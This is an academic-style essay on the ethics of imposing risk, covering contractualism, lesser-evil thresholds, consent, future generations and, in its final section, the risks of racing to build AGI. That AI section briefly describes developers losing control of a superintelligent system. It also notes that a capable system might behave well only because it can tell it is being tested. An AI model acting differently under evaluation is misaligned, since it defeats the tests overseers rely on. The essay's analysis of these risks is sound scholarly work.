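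The ex ante view may also permit too much. A lottery that selected a few healthy people and killed them for their organs might improve everyone's chance of a long life, yet few people would accept it. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the view has far-reaching implications that contractualists and many other nonconsequentialists would find very hard to accept, and recommends judging complaints ex post. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky practices deserve compensation. If a person's good prospects already answered her complaint about the risk, it is unclear what complaint she has once she is injured.

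But judging complaints ex post seems to forbid too much. Air travel is almost certain to kill somebody eventually, and no passenger's convenience matters as much as that person's life. *The Luckless and the Doomed* treats this as a real problem for the ex post view but does not rule it out.

The ex ante view can also favour saving fewer lives. Suppose a health service can either remove a 20 percent risk of death from 1,000 people, which would save about 200, or remove a 0.1 percent risk from a million people, which would save about 1,000. The ex ante view favours the smaller group because its members have the strongest individual claims. John (2014) discusses this conflict between helping those most at risk and saving the greater number in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*. He thinks ex ante contractualism captures most people's intuitions in many such cases, but that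 it may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

### A chance of killing everyone and a certainty of killing some

The choice between the two kinds of complaint matters most when two activities impose the same risk on each person in different ways. Suppose an experiment has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in a region of a million people. In another region of a million, a new industrial process is certain to kill 10,000 people, but nobody can tell who they will be. Both would bring the same benefits.

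| | Experiment | Industrial process |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that someone dies | 1% | 100% |
| Chance that everyone dies | 1% | 0% |

The two are equally hard to justify on the ex ante view, and also for someone who multiplies expected deaths by a fixed ratio. At a ratio of five to one, either would have to save 50,000 lives to be justified.

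Some contractualists would instead discount the strongest complaint by the probability that someone will have it. The experiment then looks far better, since there is a 99 percent chance that nobody will have a complaint about being killed. But it would look equally good whether it threatened one person or ten million. Because this approach ignores the number of deaths, it is a poor guide to catastrophes.

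The experiment is also fairer, because everyone in the region will live or die together. The industrial process benefits 990,000 survivors partly at the expense of 10,000 others. Those 10,000 can claim that others gained by sacrificing them, and their claim is stronger than that of people killed by the experiment.

But several practical considerations count against the experiment. If the industrial process kills people gradually, its managers can look for a safer method after the first deaths and must reconsider whether continuing is necessary, whereas nobody can correct the experiment once it has gone wrong. The survivors of the industrial process can also compensate the families of the dead, while the experiment might leave no families to compensate. And if the million people share a language or way of life found nowhere else, their all dying together would destroy that too.

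The evidence is also likely to differ. People can count deaths from an industrial process, but a 1 percent estimate for an unprecedented disaster may be little more than a guess. This suggests that two activities may not be equally justified even if they impose the same individual risks and the same expected deaths. The industrial process may be harder to justify to the people it kills, but those who want to run the experiment should need better evidence and should have to search more thoroughly for alternatives before they start.

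### Thresholds and probabilities

A ratio is easy to extend to risks. If killing one bystander is justified only by saving at least five lives, an agent can compare the expected number of lives saved with the expected number of bystanders killed. An act that is certain to save three people and has a 50 percent chance of killing a bystander meets the ratio, because three is more than five times one half. The marginal comparison works the same way, using the extra expected lives saved and lost.

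A fixed threshold is much harder to extend to risky acts. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives, and killing a bystander offers a 10 percent chance of saving 10,000 people. The expected number of people saved is 1,000, which meets the threshold, but killing the bystander will probably save no one. If deontologists instead require a high probability of saving at least 1,000 people, they need a second threshold for that probability.

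The risk to the bystander raises a similar problem for any deontologist who holds that the constraint against killing applies only when the chance of killing someone is at least one in 1,000. A person could then perform 10,000 separate acts, each with a one in 2,000 chance of killing someone, and kill five people on average without ever engaging the constraint. Discounting the weight of the constraint by the probability of killing avoids this result.

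An agent who discounts correctly still needs a rule for choosing. Under classical decision theory, she should take the option with the greatest probability-weighted support from her reasons. That would make turning the trolley a duty whenever it is the lesser evil. Lazar and Graham (2019), in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, argue that this is a mistake because people are often permitted, but not required, to do the lesser evil.

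They reject two simpler explanations of this freedom. One is that killing somebody is too great a personal burden to demand of Engineer. But suppose she will never see the results and will forget making the choice. Her burden is then tiny compared with the lives at stake, yet it still seems that she need not turn the trolley.

The other explanation is that turning the trolley and leaving it alone are roughly equal in value. Lazar and Graham test this with a case in which six people are on the main track, with one some distance ahead of the other five. One lever diverts the trolley immediately, killing one person on the side track and saving all six. The other diverts it only after it has hit the first of the six, so it saves five. Engineer does not know which lever is which.

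Anyone who knew which lever was better would have to use it or do nothing, since it would be wrong to kill the person on the side track and save only five when six could live. If doing nothing is roughly as good as the better result and better than the worse one, an even chance of either result is worse than doing nothing. Engineer would therefore have to let all six die. Lazar and Graham think this conclusion is clearly wrong, and that she may pull either lever if each is equally likely to be the better one.

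Their own explanation is that a requirement is harder to justify than a permission. A moral requirement for Engineer to kill Workman would endorse his death more fully than a permission would, and so give less protection to his status as someone whom others may not sacrifice. They propose that a person may decline an option that is better in expectation if it would impose an unreasonable extra expected burden on other people. She may also decline it if the extra burden on her is unreasonable or if it is better only because it benefits her.

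The rule leaves room for judgement. In another example, pulling the lever could kill one person and save 20, or it could kill two and save only five. Lazar and Graham do not know how likely the worse outcome must be before it becomes wrong to pull the lever, but they think the answer should depend on all the lives at stake.

They are also unsure what to say when different options endanger different people. They tentatively treat whoever bears the cost as an anonymous placeholder, though both are uneasy about this. At least one of them also sees a weak reason to prefer risks that are spread more widely, but that reason does not distinguish the experiment from the industrial process, since both expose a million people to the same risk. Treating people as placeholders also ignores whether those at risk stand to gain, which may matter a great deal.

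### Expected beneficiaries

A rescuer may break an unconscious climber's wrist to save her from a broken leg, but may not break a stranger's wrist to save the climber's leg. McMahan makes this kind of contrast part of the standard for the lesser evil in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*. Harming someone can be justified if it prevents an only slightly greater harm to the same person, but if somebody else benefits, the harm prevented must be substantially greater.

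McMahan and Gerhard Øverland apply a similar distinction to war. Suppose a government is massacring the A-people and will kill 2,000 of a population of 10,000 unless another state intervenes. The B-people live nearby and are in no danger. McMahan and Øverland think the A-people have weaker protection than the B-people against harm that the intervention causes as a side effect, because the A-people are expected to benefit from it and the B-people are bystanders.

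This can change which attack is necessary. Suppose that the intervening state can stop the massacre by bombing a base near the A-people, which will kill about 100 of them, or a base near the B-people, which will kill about 60 of them. If everyone's death counts equally, it should bomb the second base. But suppose that a B-person's death counts five times as much as the death of someone the state could save, and an A-person's only twice as much. The weighted totals are then 200 for the first base and 300 for the second, so the state should bomb the first. (These weights are only illustrative.)

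The A-people have good reason to accept the attack in advance, since it reduces each person's risk of death from 20 percent to 1 percent. But most of the 100 people it kills would have survived the massacre, so they end up far worse off. The case for giving their deaths less weight therefore depends on judging their complaints at least partly ex ante.

*Harming the Beneficiaries of Humanitarian Intervention* doubts that expected benefit can be a justification in its own right, and questions whether the principle applies to groups and how much benefiting people matters in humanitarian wars. A group can gain from an intervention even if some of its members do not. Suppose that one A-person lives in a remote valley where her risk from the massacre is 1 percent, but so close to the base that her risk from the bombing is 5 percent. It would be a mistake to discount her death because her neighbours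 are better off.

### Consent and refusal

Benefiting from a risk is different from agreeing to it. McMahan treats consent as a separate justification for harm, because a person who consents waives her right. Lazar and Graham give an example in which Bob freely agrees to let a bystander turn a trolley toward him to save Bill, although he would prefer that she didn't. They think she may kill Bob to save Bill, but doesn't have to. Bob gains nothing, but because he consents, the act doesn't have to save many more lives than it takes.

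*Hypothetical consent*, which is what someone would agree to if asked, does not waive a right in the same way. It matters most when the person cannot be asked, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient. If the patient is awake, what she says matters more than anyone's prediction of it. People also might not agree to something that is expected to benefit them. A patient whose religion forbids blood transfusions might refuse one that would save her life, and if the surgeon knows this, the medical benefit is a poor reason to think she would consent.

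Expected benefit is weaker still, because it does not show that the person wants the benefit given the risk. It can reduce how much good an agent must do to justify imposing a risk, but it does not remove the person's right not to be harmed. An intervening state may have to rely on expected benefit, or on guesses about what people would consent to, because people under a murderous government usually cannot hold a free vote.

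Members of a group may also disagree about whether they want help. In Abuse, a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man is beating his five adult children. Four competently refuse help and one asks for it. Many people think a neighbour may use force to stop him, so the majority's refusal cannot always be decisive. Some philosophers, including McMahan and Frowe, conclude that it is enough for some victims not to refuse.

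Jonathan Parry proposes the *Proportionate Consent Requirement* instead. If a victim validly refuses protection, a rescuer must leave out the benefit to that victim when deciding whether the rescue is proportionate. In Abuse, protecting the one child who wants help is enough to justify force against the father. In Parry's Elevator, an aggressor is sawing through the cable of a lift with five people inside. Rescuer can save them only with a grenade that will also kill a bystander. If saving five people justifies killing one as a side effect, but saving four does not, then Rescuer may not throw the grenade when even one of the five validly refuses.

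The same reasoning applies to the A-people if the state can stop the massacre only by bombing the base near the B-people. If at least five lives must be saved for each person killed, killing 60 B-people requires saving at least 300. If 9,000 of the 10,000 A-people refuse the intervention, and everyone's risk is the same, only about 200 of the 2,000 expected deaths still count toward justifying the attack, so it is disproportionate.

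Critics worry that this requirement lets a minority block the rescue of everyone else. In Elevator, four people who want to live will die because one person refuses. A defender can answer that the refusal removes only one reason for killing the bystander, and that the remaining reasons are not enough to override the bystander's right. This answer is good as long as the refusal is genuine and informed.

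Bowen, in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, thinks defenders need consent only when they would put the intended beneficiaries at risk. He agrees with Parry that partial refusal can matter, and argues that there must be some principle for combining people's different answers. No such principle can let the A-people consent on behalf of the B-people, however many A-people agree.

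### When gains and risks fall on different people

Expected benefit therefore lowers the standard only for the people who receive it. Suppose a power station provides cheap electricity to a million people and gives the 1,000 who live beside it a 1 percent risk of a fatal disease. The average person gains, but if the neighbours get only the same cheap electricity as everyone else, the benefit is unlikely to be worth the risk to them. The ten expected deaths then need a full lesser-evil justification, and small savings for other people are probably not enough.

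The owner could pay the neighbours enough that each of them could expect to benefit overall from the station, but this would not show that they had consented. Nor would it justify every way of harming them, since people who would gain from an organ lottery still have a right not to be killed for their organs. McMahan thinks the standard for the lesser evil also depends partly on whether an act prevents harm or merely makes people better off, so cheaper electricity should count for less than protection from a massacre.

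The people put at risk must also benefit compared with the safer alternatives. Suppose a filter would halve the neighbours' risk and slightly raise everyone's bills. With the payments, the neighbours may be better off with the unfiltered station than with no station. But compared with a filtered station that came with the same payments, they would be accepting an extra 0.5 percent risk of death for slightly cheaper electricity. If the savings do not outweigh that risk for them, they are not expected beneficiaries of leaving out the filter, and the owner must justify the extra risk as though they were bystanders.

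## Whether future generations count as bystanders

People who will be born in a hundred years seem to be bystanders. They have done nothing to make themselves liable to harm, since nobody can threaten anyone before existing. The owner of a power station also can't pay them or ask what they think, as she can with the people who live beside it now. This suggests that present people may harm them only to prevent something much worse.

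Being innocent is not enough to make future people bystanders. An agent needs a lesser-evil justification when her act infringes somebody's right. Workman clearly has such a right, since he exists whatever Engineer does and turning the trolley leaves him far worse off. Some future people will likewise exist whatever we do and be left far worse off by our choice. Others will exist only because of the choice that seems to harm them, and if humanity dies out, there will be no future people to harm.

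### People who will exist anyway

Suppose a firm buries a canister of toxic waste in a field. Ten years later the canister leaks and blinds a six-year-old girl, whom her parents would have conceived whatever the firm did. She did not exist when the firm buried the canister, so she had no rights then, but she has rights when the waste blinds her, and the firm caused that injury. If the leak had instead blinded an eleven-year-old boy, who was a baby when the firm buried the canister, his complaint would hardly be stronger than hers.

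The firm therefore needs the same justification as it would for blinding a bystander today. If a sealed vault would have cost only a little more, burying the waste in the field was unnecessary. The delay matters only indirectly. Someone may find the canister before it leaks, or doctors may learn to cure the injury, and either possibility lowers the expected harm. But the girl cannot defend herself in advance, and the firm may no longer exist when she claims compensation. Frowe thinks remedies such as self-defence and compensation help to make ordinary risks permissible, so their absence counts against the firm.

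### People whose existence depends on the choice

Few people in the distant future will be like the girl. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit pointed out that a person's existence depends on when her parents conceived her. If they had conceived a month later, a different egg and sperm would have produced somebody else. A policy that changes how people work and travel also changes when they have children, so after enough generations everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed without the policy.

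*In defense of no one* (Bowen and Goodrich 2025) adapts one of Parfit's examples. In Two Policies, Alma can Deplete or Conserve. If she Depletes, people will live slightly better for the next century, but several centuries later the quality of life will be much lower than if she had Conserved. The people living then will still have lives worth living, but they will be different people from those who would have lived if she had Conserved. Depletion seems wrong, yet these people cannot complain that it made them worse off, because without it they would not have existed. This is the *non-identity problem*.

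Alma harms no one if harming people means making them worse off than they were before or would otherwise have been. Some philosophers use a broader definition. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, argues that a person can be harmed either by losing well-being or by suffering ill-being. On this view, a policy that gave people a painful disease could harm them even if they would not have existed without it. Bowen and Goodrich doubt that anyone has a right against this kind of harm, and add that Depletion need not cause it, because the later lives may contain less that is good without containing anything bad in itself.

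But suppose Depletion does cause a painful disease, and that people have a right against such harm. McMahan relaxes the standard for expected beneficiaries, but the disease's victims resemble them only weakly. Although the victims have lives worth living, creating people does not prevent any harm to them.

If Depletion infringes no right, it may still be wrong because it makes the future worse overall. Alma then has to compare gains with losses, without the extra weight that a bystander's right would give the losses. Suppose Depletion would produce 100 units of benefit for people over the next century and a loss of 60 for later generations, while a more moderate policy would produce a benefit of 40 and a loss of 10. Compared with the moderate policy, Depletion adds 60 units of benefit and 50 of loss. If every unit counts equally, Alma may choose Depletion. If later losses counted five times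 as much, as harms to bystanders have in earlier examples, the extra loss would count as 250 and Depletion would be unnecessary. So which policy is permissible could depend on whether the same people would exist under both.

Parfit thought we should object to a choice equally strongly whether or not the people it affects would have existed anyway. This view is hard to combine with extra protection for bystanders. A deontologist who agrees with him has to either give Alma's successors a protection that does not depend on anyone being worse off, or give the blinded girl less protection. Contractualists have proposed ways in which Alma might wrong her successors, and so have sufficientarians, who hold that everyone should have enough. Bowen and Goodrich think these proposals rest on controversial commitments that others are free to reject.

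### Liability when nobody is wronged

Bowen and Goodrich use the term *Wrong Restriction* for the view that a person is liable to defensive harm only if her act would wrong someone. Thomson, Quong and Frowe all accept this view in some form. Suppose someone can stop Alma only by injuring her. On this view, if Alma's act would wrong nobody, she is not liable, and injuring her requires a lesser-evil justification.

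Bowen and Goodrich reject that result. If Alma were not liable, injuring her would wrong her, and she might have a claim to compensation, which seems implausible when she is culpably doing something seriously wrong. They also imagine that injuring Bea just as badly would startle Alma into stopping. It seems clear that one ought to injure Alma instead, even if Bea's injury would be slightly less severe. This is not merely an objection to using Bea, they argue, because Alma should still bear the injury if a bomb prevents the effects of Depletion and injures either woman only as a side effect.

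The case of Bea shows that Alma's injuries should count for less, but it doesn't necessarily show that Alma has lost her right. Someone who accepts the Wrong Restriction could discount harm to culpable people when deciding which outcome is the lesser evil. This reply works less well against the argument about compensation, but that argument depends on the intuition that we would owe Alma nothing.

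Bowen and Goodrich propose replacing the Wrong Restriction with the *Impermissibility Restriction*, under which a person can be liable only if her act would be impermissible, all things considered. On their view, the harm must still be proportionate, so not every impermissible act makes a person liable to serious harm.

The proposal changes little for people like the blinded girl. If burying the waste was unjustified, the firm's managers threatened to wrong her and could be liable under either restriction. If burying it was the lesser evil, they acted permissibly, so the Impermissibility Restriction rules out their liability, just as it rules out Engineer's.

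The proposal changes much more in Two Policies. Alma can be liable even though nobody in the future has a right that she Conserve. Her injuries would then weigh less than a bystander's, so someone trying to stop her would not have to accept as large a drop in the chance of success to spare her as they would to spare a bystander. But the proposal concerns what others may do to Alma, not what would justify Depletion. Bowen and Goodrich stipulate that Depletion is impermissible, so their argument cannot show how large a benefit would have made it permissible.

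It is also unclear how much harm Alma would be liable to, since she has no victim whose injury one could compare with hers. Bowen and Goodrich accept that anyone who, like McMahan, treats liability as a matter of distributing harm fairly would need a way to compare Alma's injury with a loss of well-being that falls on no particular person. It is not obvious, either, whom she would have to compensate if she succeeded.

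Their proposal also affects the dispute between internalists and externalists about necessity. Internalists must explain why Victim is not liable to defensive harm if she kills Threatener when she could safely retreat. Under the Impermissibility Restriction, externalists must explain this too, because they agree that killing him is impermissible.

### Whether ordinary acts harm too many future people

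Giving everyone in the future a bystander's full protection against anything that present people cause would avoid these complications. But MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) show in *The paralysis argument* that this might forbid a great deal.

MacAskill and Mogensen begin their argument with a trip to the supermarket, which slightly delays other drivers. A delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg. If it does, someone will exist who otherwise would not have, and everything she does will be partly a result of the trip. According to figures they cite, an American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three in every 1,000 accidents are fatal, so roughly one additional motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal accident. This new person will also change when other people have children, and the effects will spread until the trip has caused a great many deaths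 and prevented about as many.

Unlike consequentialists, people who think killing is worse than failing to save cannot treat the deaths the trip might cause as cancelled out by the deaths it might prevent. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to rolling enchanted dice, where a low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone. The person who rolls gets a dollar either way, but most deontologists would refuse.

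Suppose the trip causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000. If each death you cause counts five times as much as each one you prevent, the trip is as bad as a net loss of 4,000 lives. Staying at home also affects who will die, but you merely allow those deaths. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that saving people yourself does not seem to carry extra weight over letting others save them, as killing does over letting die. If you can give the only vial of a drug to one patient or let someone else use it to save five, you should let the other person save the five. The lives you save by going out therefore don't restore the balance in favour of the trip. It follows that you should do as little as possible for your whole life.

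MacAskill and Mogensen regard this as absurd and use it to challenge deontology. The non-identity problem only partly helps deontologists. The new motorist cannot complain that the trip caused her to exist, but the pedestrian she hits might well have existed anyway. MacAskill and Mogensen expect it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by the trip owed their existence to it.

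A more natural reply is that such remote effects are not harms the shopper does. James Lenman argues that agents should ordinarily disregard consequences that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that no single probability could mark the limit of what is foreseeable, because a single cutoff would mean that if you could ignore a tiny chance of killing one person, you could also ignore the same chance of killing a million.

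Others might say that the later motorist's choices, not yours, cause the accident. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, suggests that we normally use a narrower idea of causing, on which your mother's schoolteacher did not cause your birth. MacAskill and Mogensen counter this kind of reply with the example of an arms dealer who sells weapons to a dictator. The dictator's choice to murder civilians does not excuse the sale. They add that if you press a button on a mysterious machine, knowing that it will kill someone in the audience, you kill that person, however complicated the machinery is.

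These cases are less like the trip than they seem, because the dealer knows what the dictator will do and the person who presses the button knows who will die. The shopper has no reason to think that anyone in particular will be worse off if she goes out. Someone could therefore condemn the dealer and still doubt that the shopper does the kind of harm that should count five times over.

Another doubt is whether staying still only allows things to happen. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you suffocate her by refusing to move, you have killed her. MacAskill and Mogensen admit they are not sure which feature of the case makes this a killing, but they think inactivity normally counts as allowing, and that critics would have to show why it does not here.

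Charlotte Unruh (2023) replies in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* that when an act does not raise anyone's ex ante risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. As far as anyone can tell, the shopper's trip is as likely to save any given future person as to kill her. The deaths it causes therefore carry no extra weight, and the deaths it prevents offset them. Burying the waste does raise people's risk, so the stronger reason against doing harm still applies to the firm.

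MacAskill and Mogensen raise a difficulty for a similar view, on which an act is permissible if it leaves nobody worse off in expectation. Following Frances Kamm, they imagine a town considering buying a self-driving ambulance that will run over a pedestrian if it must do so to get a larger number of patients to hospital. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so buying the ambulance improves everyone's prospects, yet MacAskill and Mogensen think using it would be impermissible. The enchanted dice raise the same difficulty, because if they are as likely to save any given person as to kill her, rolling them does not raise her overall risk of death.

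Unruh's principle may withstand the ambulance case if it applies to each journey as well as to the purchase. An ambulance speeding toward a pedestrian greatly raises her risk, and anyone watching can see who she is. Nobody will ever be able to identify a person endangered in this way by the supermarket trip, because nobody could trace its effects. The dice case is harder to answer, though few ordinary acts resemble it. Paralysis seems less plausible than either verdict, so the principle is still the most promising way to protect people like the blinded girl without forbidding the shopping.

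MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution. Their argument for paralysis assumes that an act's foreseeable good is small compared with its distant effects. This is not true of acts meant to improve the distant future, such as reducing the risk of a pandemic that could end humanity, and the expected benefit of those acts may outweigh the harm they cause. But this solution would permit little else, so a person could escape paralysis only by devoting her life to improving the distant future. Anyone who finds that too demanding has a reason to prefer Unruh's reply.

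### People who will never exist

If humanity ends, the people who would have lived later never come into existence, so they have no right to be created that an act could infringe by preventing their births. But if someone causes a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people alive at the time, nearly all of the victims are bystanders.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a contractualist, thinks that the wrong of causing extinction lies in what happens to people who exist. They can object to dying early, to suffering, and to the distress of knowing that nobody will follow them. On her view, extinction would wrong no one if everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered as a result. Johann Frick, though sympathetic to contractualism about risk, thinks that we also have reason to preserve humanity because it is valuable for its own sake, not because more happy people would make the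 world better.

Finneron-Burns and Frick disagree most clearly about a case in which nobody dies. Suppose that every living person has freely decided against having children, and humanity can continue only through a machine that stores eggs and sperm and could raise a new generation. Carol destroys the machine, and nobody else minds. Finneron-Burns would find nothing wrong with this, but Frick could say that Carol has destroyed something of immense value. If he is right and the loss is great enough to make her act impermissible, Bowen and Goodrich's view implies that she could be liable to some harm inflicted to stop her.

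Real threats to humanity would kill people, so both views require a lesser-evil justification for them. The views differ about how much is at stake beyond those deaths. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. For Finneron-Burns, killing the last 1 percent would wrong about 80 million more people, which is terrible but much less than the wrong of killing the other nearly eight billion. Frick can agree with Parfit that killing the last 1 percent involves a special loss, but he can't accept a total that counts every happy life humanity might have contained.

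Contractualists do not add up complaints, but someone who does can quantify the difference. Suppose an experiment has a one in a million chance of killing everyone, and waiting ten years would remove the risk. Going ahead now causes 8,000 expected deaths. If each counts five times as much as a life saved, the early experiment must save at least 40,000 more lives than the later one. This necessity test is already demanding without counting future generations. On Frick's view, the one in a million chance of losing humanity itself makes the early experiment even harder to justify, but this further loss does not get the extra weight given to harming bystanders, because it infringes nobody's right.

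Counting future lives can also make it easier to justify harming people who are alive now. Suppose that killing one bystander would reduce the risk of extinction by one in ten billion. If only present people count, this would save 0.8 lives on average, far too few to justify the killing. MacAskill and Mogensen quote an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that implies at least ten million billion future lives. If failing to create those lives counted the same as letting people die, the killing would save a million lives on average, far more than a ratio of five to one requires.

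Deontologists who give special weight to preventing harm, as Moore and McMahan do, have reason to resist that calculation, because people who never exist suffer nothing and creating people does not rescue them from anything. Frick's view does not support multiplying by their number either, though it leaves open how much the survival of humanity can justify doing to a person who has a right not to be killed.

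## Which standard applies to AI risk

Several companies are trying to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that is at least as good as the most capable humans at every kind of thinking. They hope to then build *superintelligence*, which would be far better than any human. Some of the people leading this work say it could kill everyone. The usual fear is that developers will fail at *alignment*, the task of making an AI system act as they intend, and will lose control of a system more capable than they are. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the risk at 10 to 25 percent, according to *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025). Others think it is much lower, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reports that scientists have no consensus on the figure.

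Nearly everyone who would die in an AI catastrophe is a bystander. A farmer in Peru who has never used an AI system has done nothing to become liable to harm. She already exists, so the puzzles about future people do not weaken her claim. Anyone who puts her life at risk needs either her consent or a lesser-evil justification, which is easier to provide if she stands to gain.

### The reasons for going ahead

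The simplest reason to build AGI is that it might do an enormous amount of good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose a race but set out the arguments for one. AGI that did what people intended could cure diseases, counteract ageing and speed up economic growth, and it is better to have these benefits sooner. Slowing down might not make AI much safer, because researchers may need more capable systems both to study and to help with the research.

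AI might also protect people from other dangers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that it could help governments avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-off risk of building superintelligence against the yearly background risk of catastrophe without it. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to build is when the proportional yearly improvement in safety has fallen to the level of that background risk. If other dangers had a 1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, people should wait only while another year of safety work improved the odds of a safe launch by more than about 1 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily AI risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that, for a similar reason, he would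 accept a 2 percent risk of extinction.

Many people in the industry and in government argue instead that a worse rival could develop AGI first. They argue that whoever first controls AGI may gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, which means enough military and economic superiority to dominate everyone else. Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In 2024 a commission that advises the United States Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

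Finally, some developers say that others will build AGI anyway. Häggström finds this reasoning in Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". The argument is more a reply to people who want a company to stop than a reason for building AGI. If the farmer will face the same danger whatever the company does, stopping does not help her.

### Defence against a rival

A government that tries to build AGI first because it expects a hostile state to use AGI to conquer it seems to be acting in self-defence. If the hostile state's leaders are culpable, they may be liable to a good deal of harm. But if the government loses control of its own AI, the farmer in Peru, who is not liable, will die as well, much as the grenade that Victor throws at Andy may hit Billy.

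The farmer keeps her right not to be killed, whatever the hostile state does. But the threat that state poses affects how much good the government would achieve by winning, so it may help to show that endangering her is the lesser evil. The government still has to meet the standard of wide proportionality toward her and toward most of the hostile state's own citizens, who have little say in what their leaders build.

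Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the case for racing as a claim about national self-interest. They note that a moral version must also assume that a particular country's victory would be much better for the world. Only the moral version could justify anything to the farmer. A country's wish to stay ahead gives her no reason to accept a risk of death, though she may have a strong interest in not living under a global dictatorship.

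It is also unclear which side is the attacker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the usual view of the race as a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races. Each scores higher by racing whatever the other does, but both score higher if neither races than if both do. Both countries are in the same position, so each government can describe its own racing as defence against the other's. If reckless racing makes the hostile leaders liable, it seems to make one's own leaders liable too, unless the two sides would use AGI very differently.

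Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these scores leave out most of the danger. Racing makes developers less cautious, which raises the risk that they lose control of AGI. It may also tempt the country that is behind to start a war before its rival succeeds. Either disaster would kill a great many people outside both countries. In an argument from national self-interest, those deaths count only if they harm the country that is racing, but in a lesser-evil justification they must all count.

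### The case for a stricter standard

Häggström compares releasing advanced AI to a stunt in a taxi. You are in the back seat with your two closest family members when a drawbridge ahead begins to rise. You would refuse if the driver offered to jump the gap to save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car.

Häggström acknowledges that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes on a taxi ride. But AI endangers eight billion people, while the taxi ride endangers four, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of harm. Unlike the taxi driver, AI companies have not asked permission from the people they endanger. Häggström concludes that an AI company has an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver. His conclusion fits well with the language of rights and lesser evils, though he does not use it. The passengers are not liable to be killed,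 so the driver needs a much better reason to endanger them than a slightly shorter journey.

He also warns against treating an acceptable level of risk as a fixed allowance. If a 2 percent risk of extinction is acceptable for one new AI system, it would seem to be acceptable for the next one too, and for every competitor's. After 35 such releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. A marginal comparison avoids this mistake. A company that already has a very useful system must show that a more dangerous one would add enough benefit to justify its release, rather than citing everything AI does for people.

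Häggström would require developers to prove that a system's risk is small before they release it, and he does not think their present tests can prove this. Testers cannot try every situation a system will meet. A capable system might also behave well only because it can tell that it is being tested, and testers expose themselves to a system before they know whether it is safe. His demand for proof supports the idea that people need stronger evidence before endangering bystanders than before harming an attacker. But the demand is hard to meet, because no test could rule out every way a new technology might go wrong.

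In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) ask who should decide what risk is acceptable. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave the public and its representatives to decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. A one-time half-percent risk of death is about equal to the risk from 50 years at that limit.

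Khlaaf and Myers West regard extinction as speculative and are not worried about it. They think AI companies use talk of extinction and of an arms race with China to justify lower safety standards than engineers apply to other dangerous systems. They and Häggström disagree about the main danger but agree that developers should not decide alone how much danger other people must accept.

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI. They base this on the right to life in international human rights law and on the *precautionary principle*, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. The principle's status in international law is disputed. Even if they are right, this duty does not determine how large a benefit would justify the risk that remains after regulation.

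### Superintelligence as surgery

Bostrom thinks comparisons with reckless gambles are misleading because they assume that people are safe if nobody builds superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine improves dramatically. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease so severe that she will die without surgery, though the surgery may also kill her.

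His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, new medicine will keep everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy as long as

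(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 percent.

These figures give a year of life lost because a developer killed someone the same weight as a year lost to disease. The stricter standard would give the year lost to killing more weight. In the table below, the first column of percentages follows Bostrom, and the others multiply the years lost through killing by five or fifty.

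| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk, equal weights | Killing counts 5 times | Killing counts 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 87% | 40% |
| 60 years | 33% | 9% | 1% |

Giving extra weight to the harm of killing changes little if every additional century of life counts in full. A deontologist who rejects an 87 percent risk of killing everyone must therefore also explain why the benefits don't justify it. One possible explanation is that making a long life many times longer does less to justify killing than saving someone from an early death. Moore and McMahan already give more importance to preventing harm than to improving the lives of people who are well off. Bostrom would reply that death at 80 is also a harm, and that people accept it only because old age is now so often miserable. He may be right, but it does not follow that a thousand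 extra years for one person can justify killing several others.

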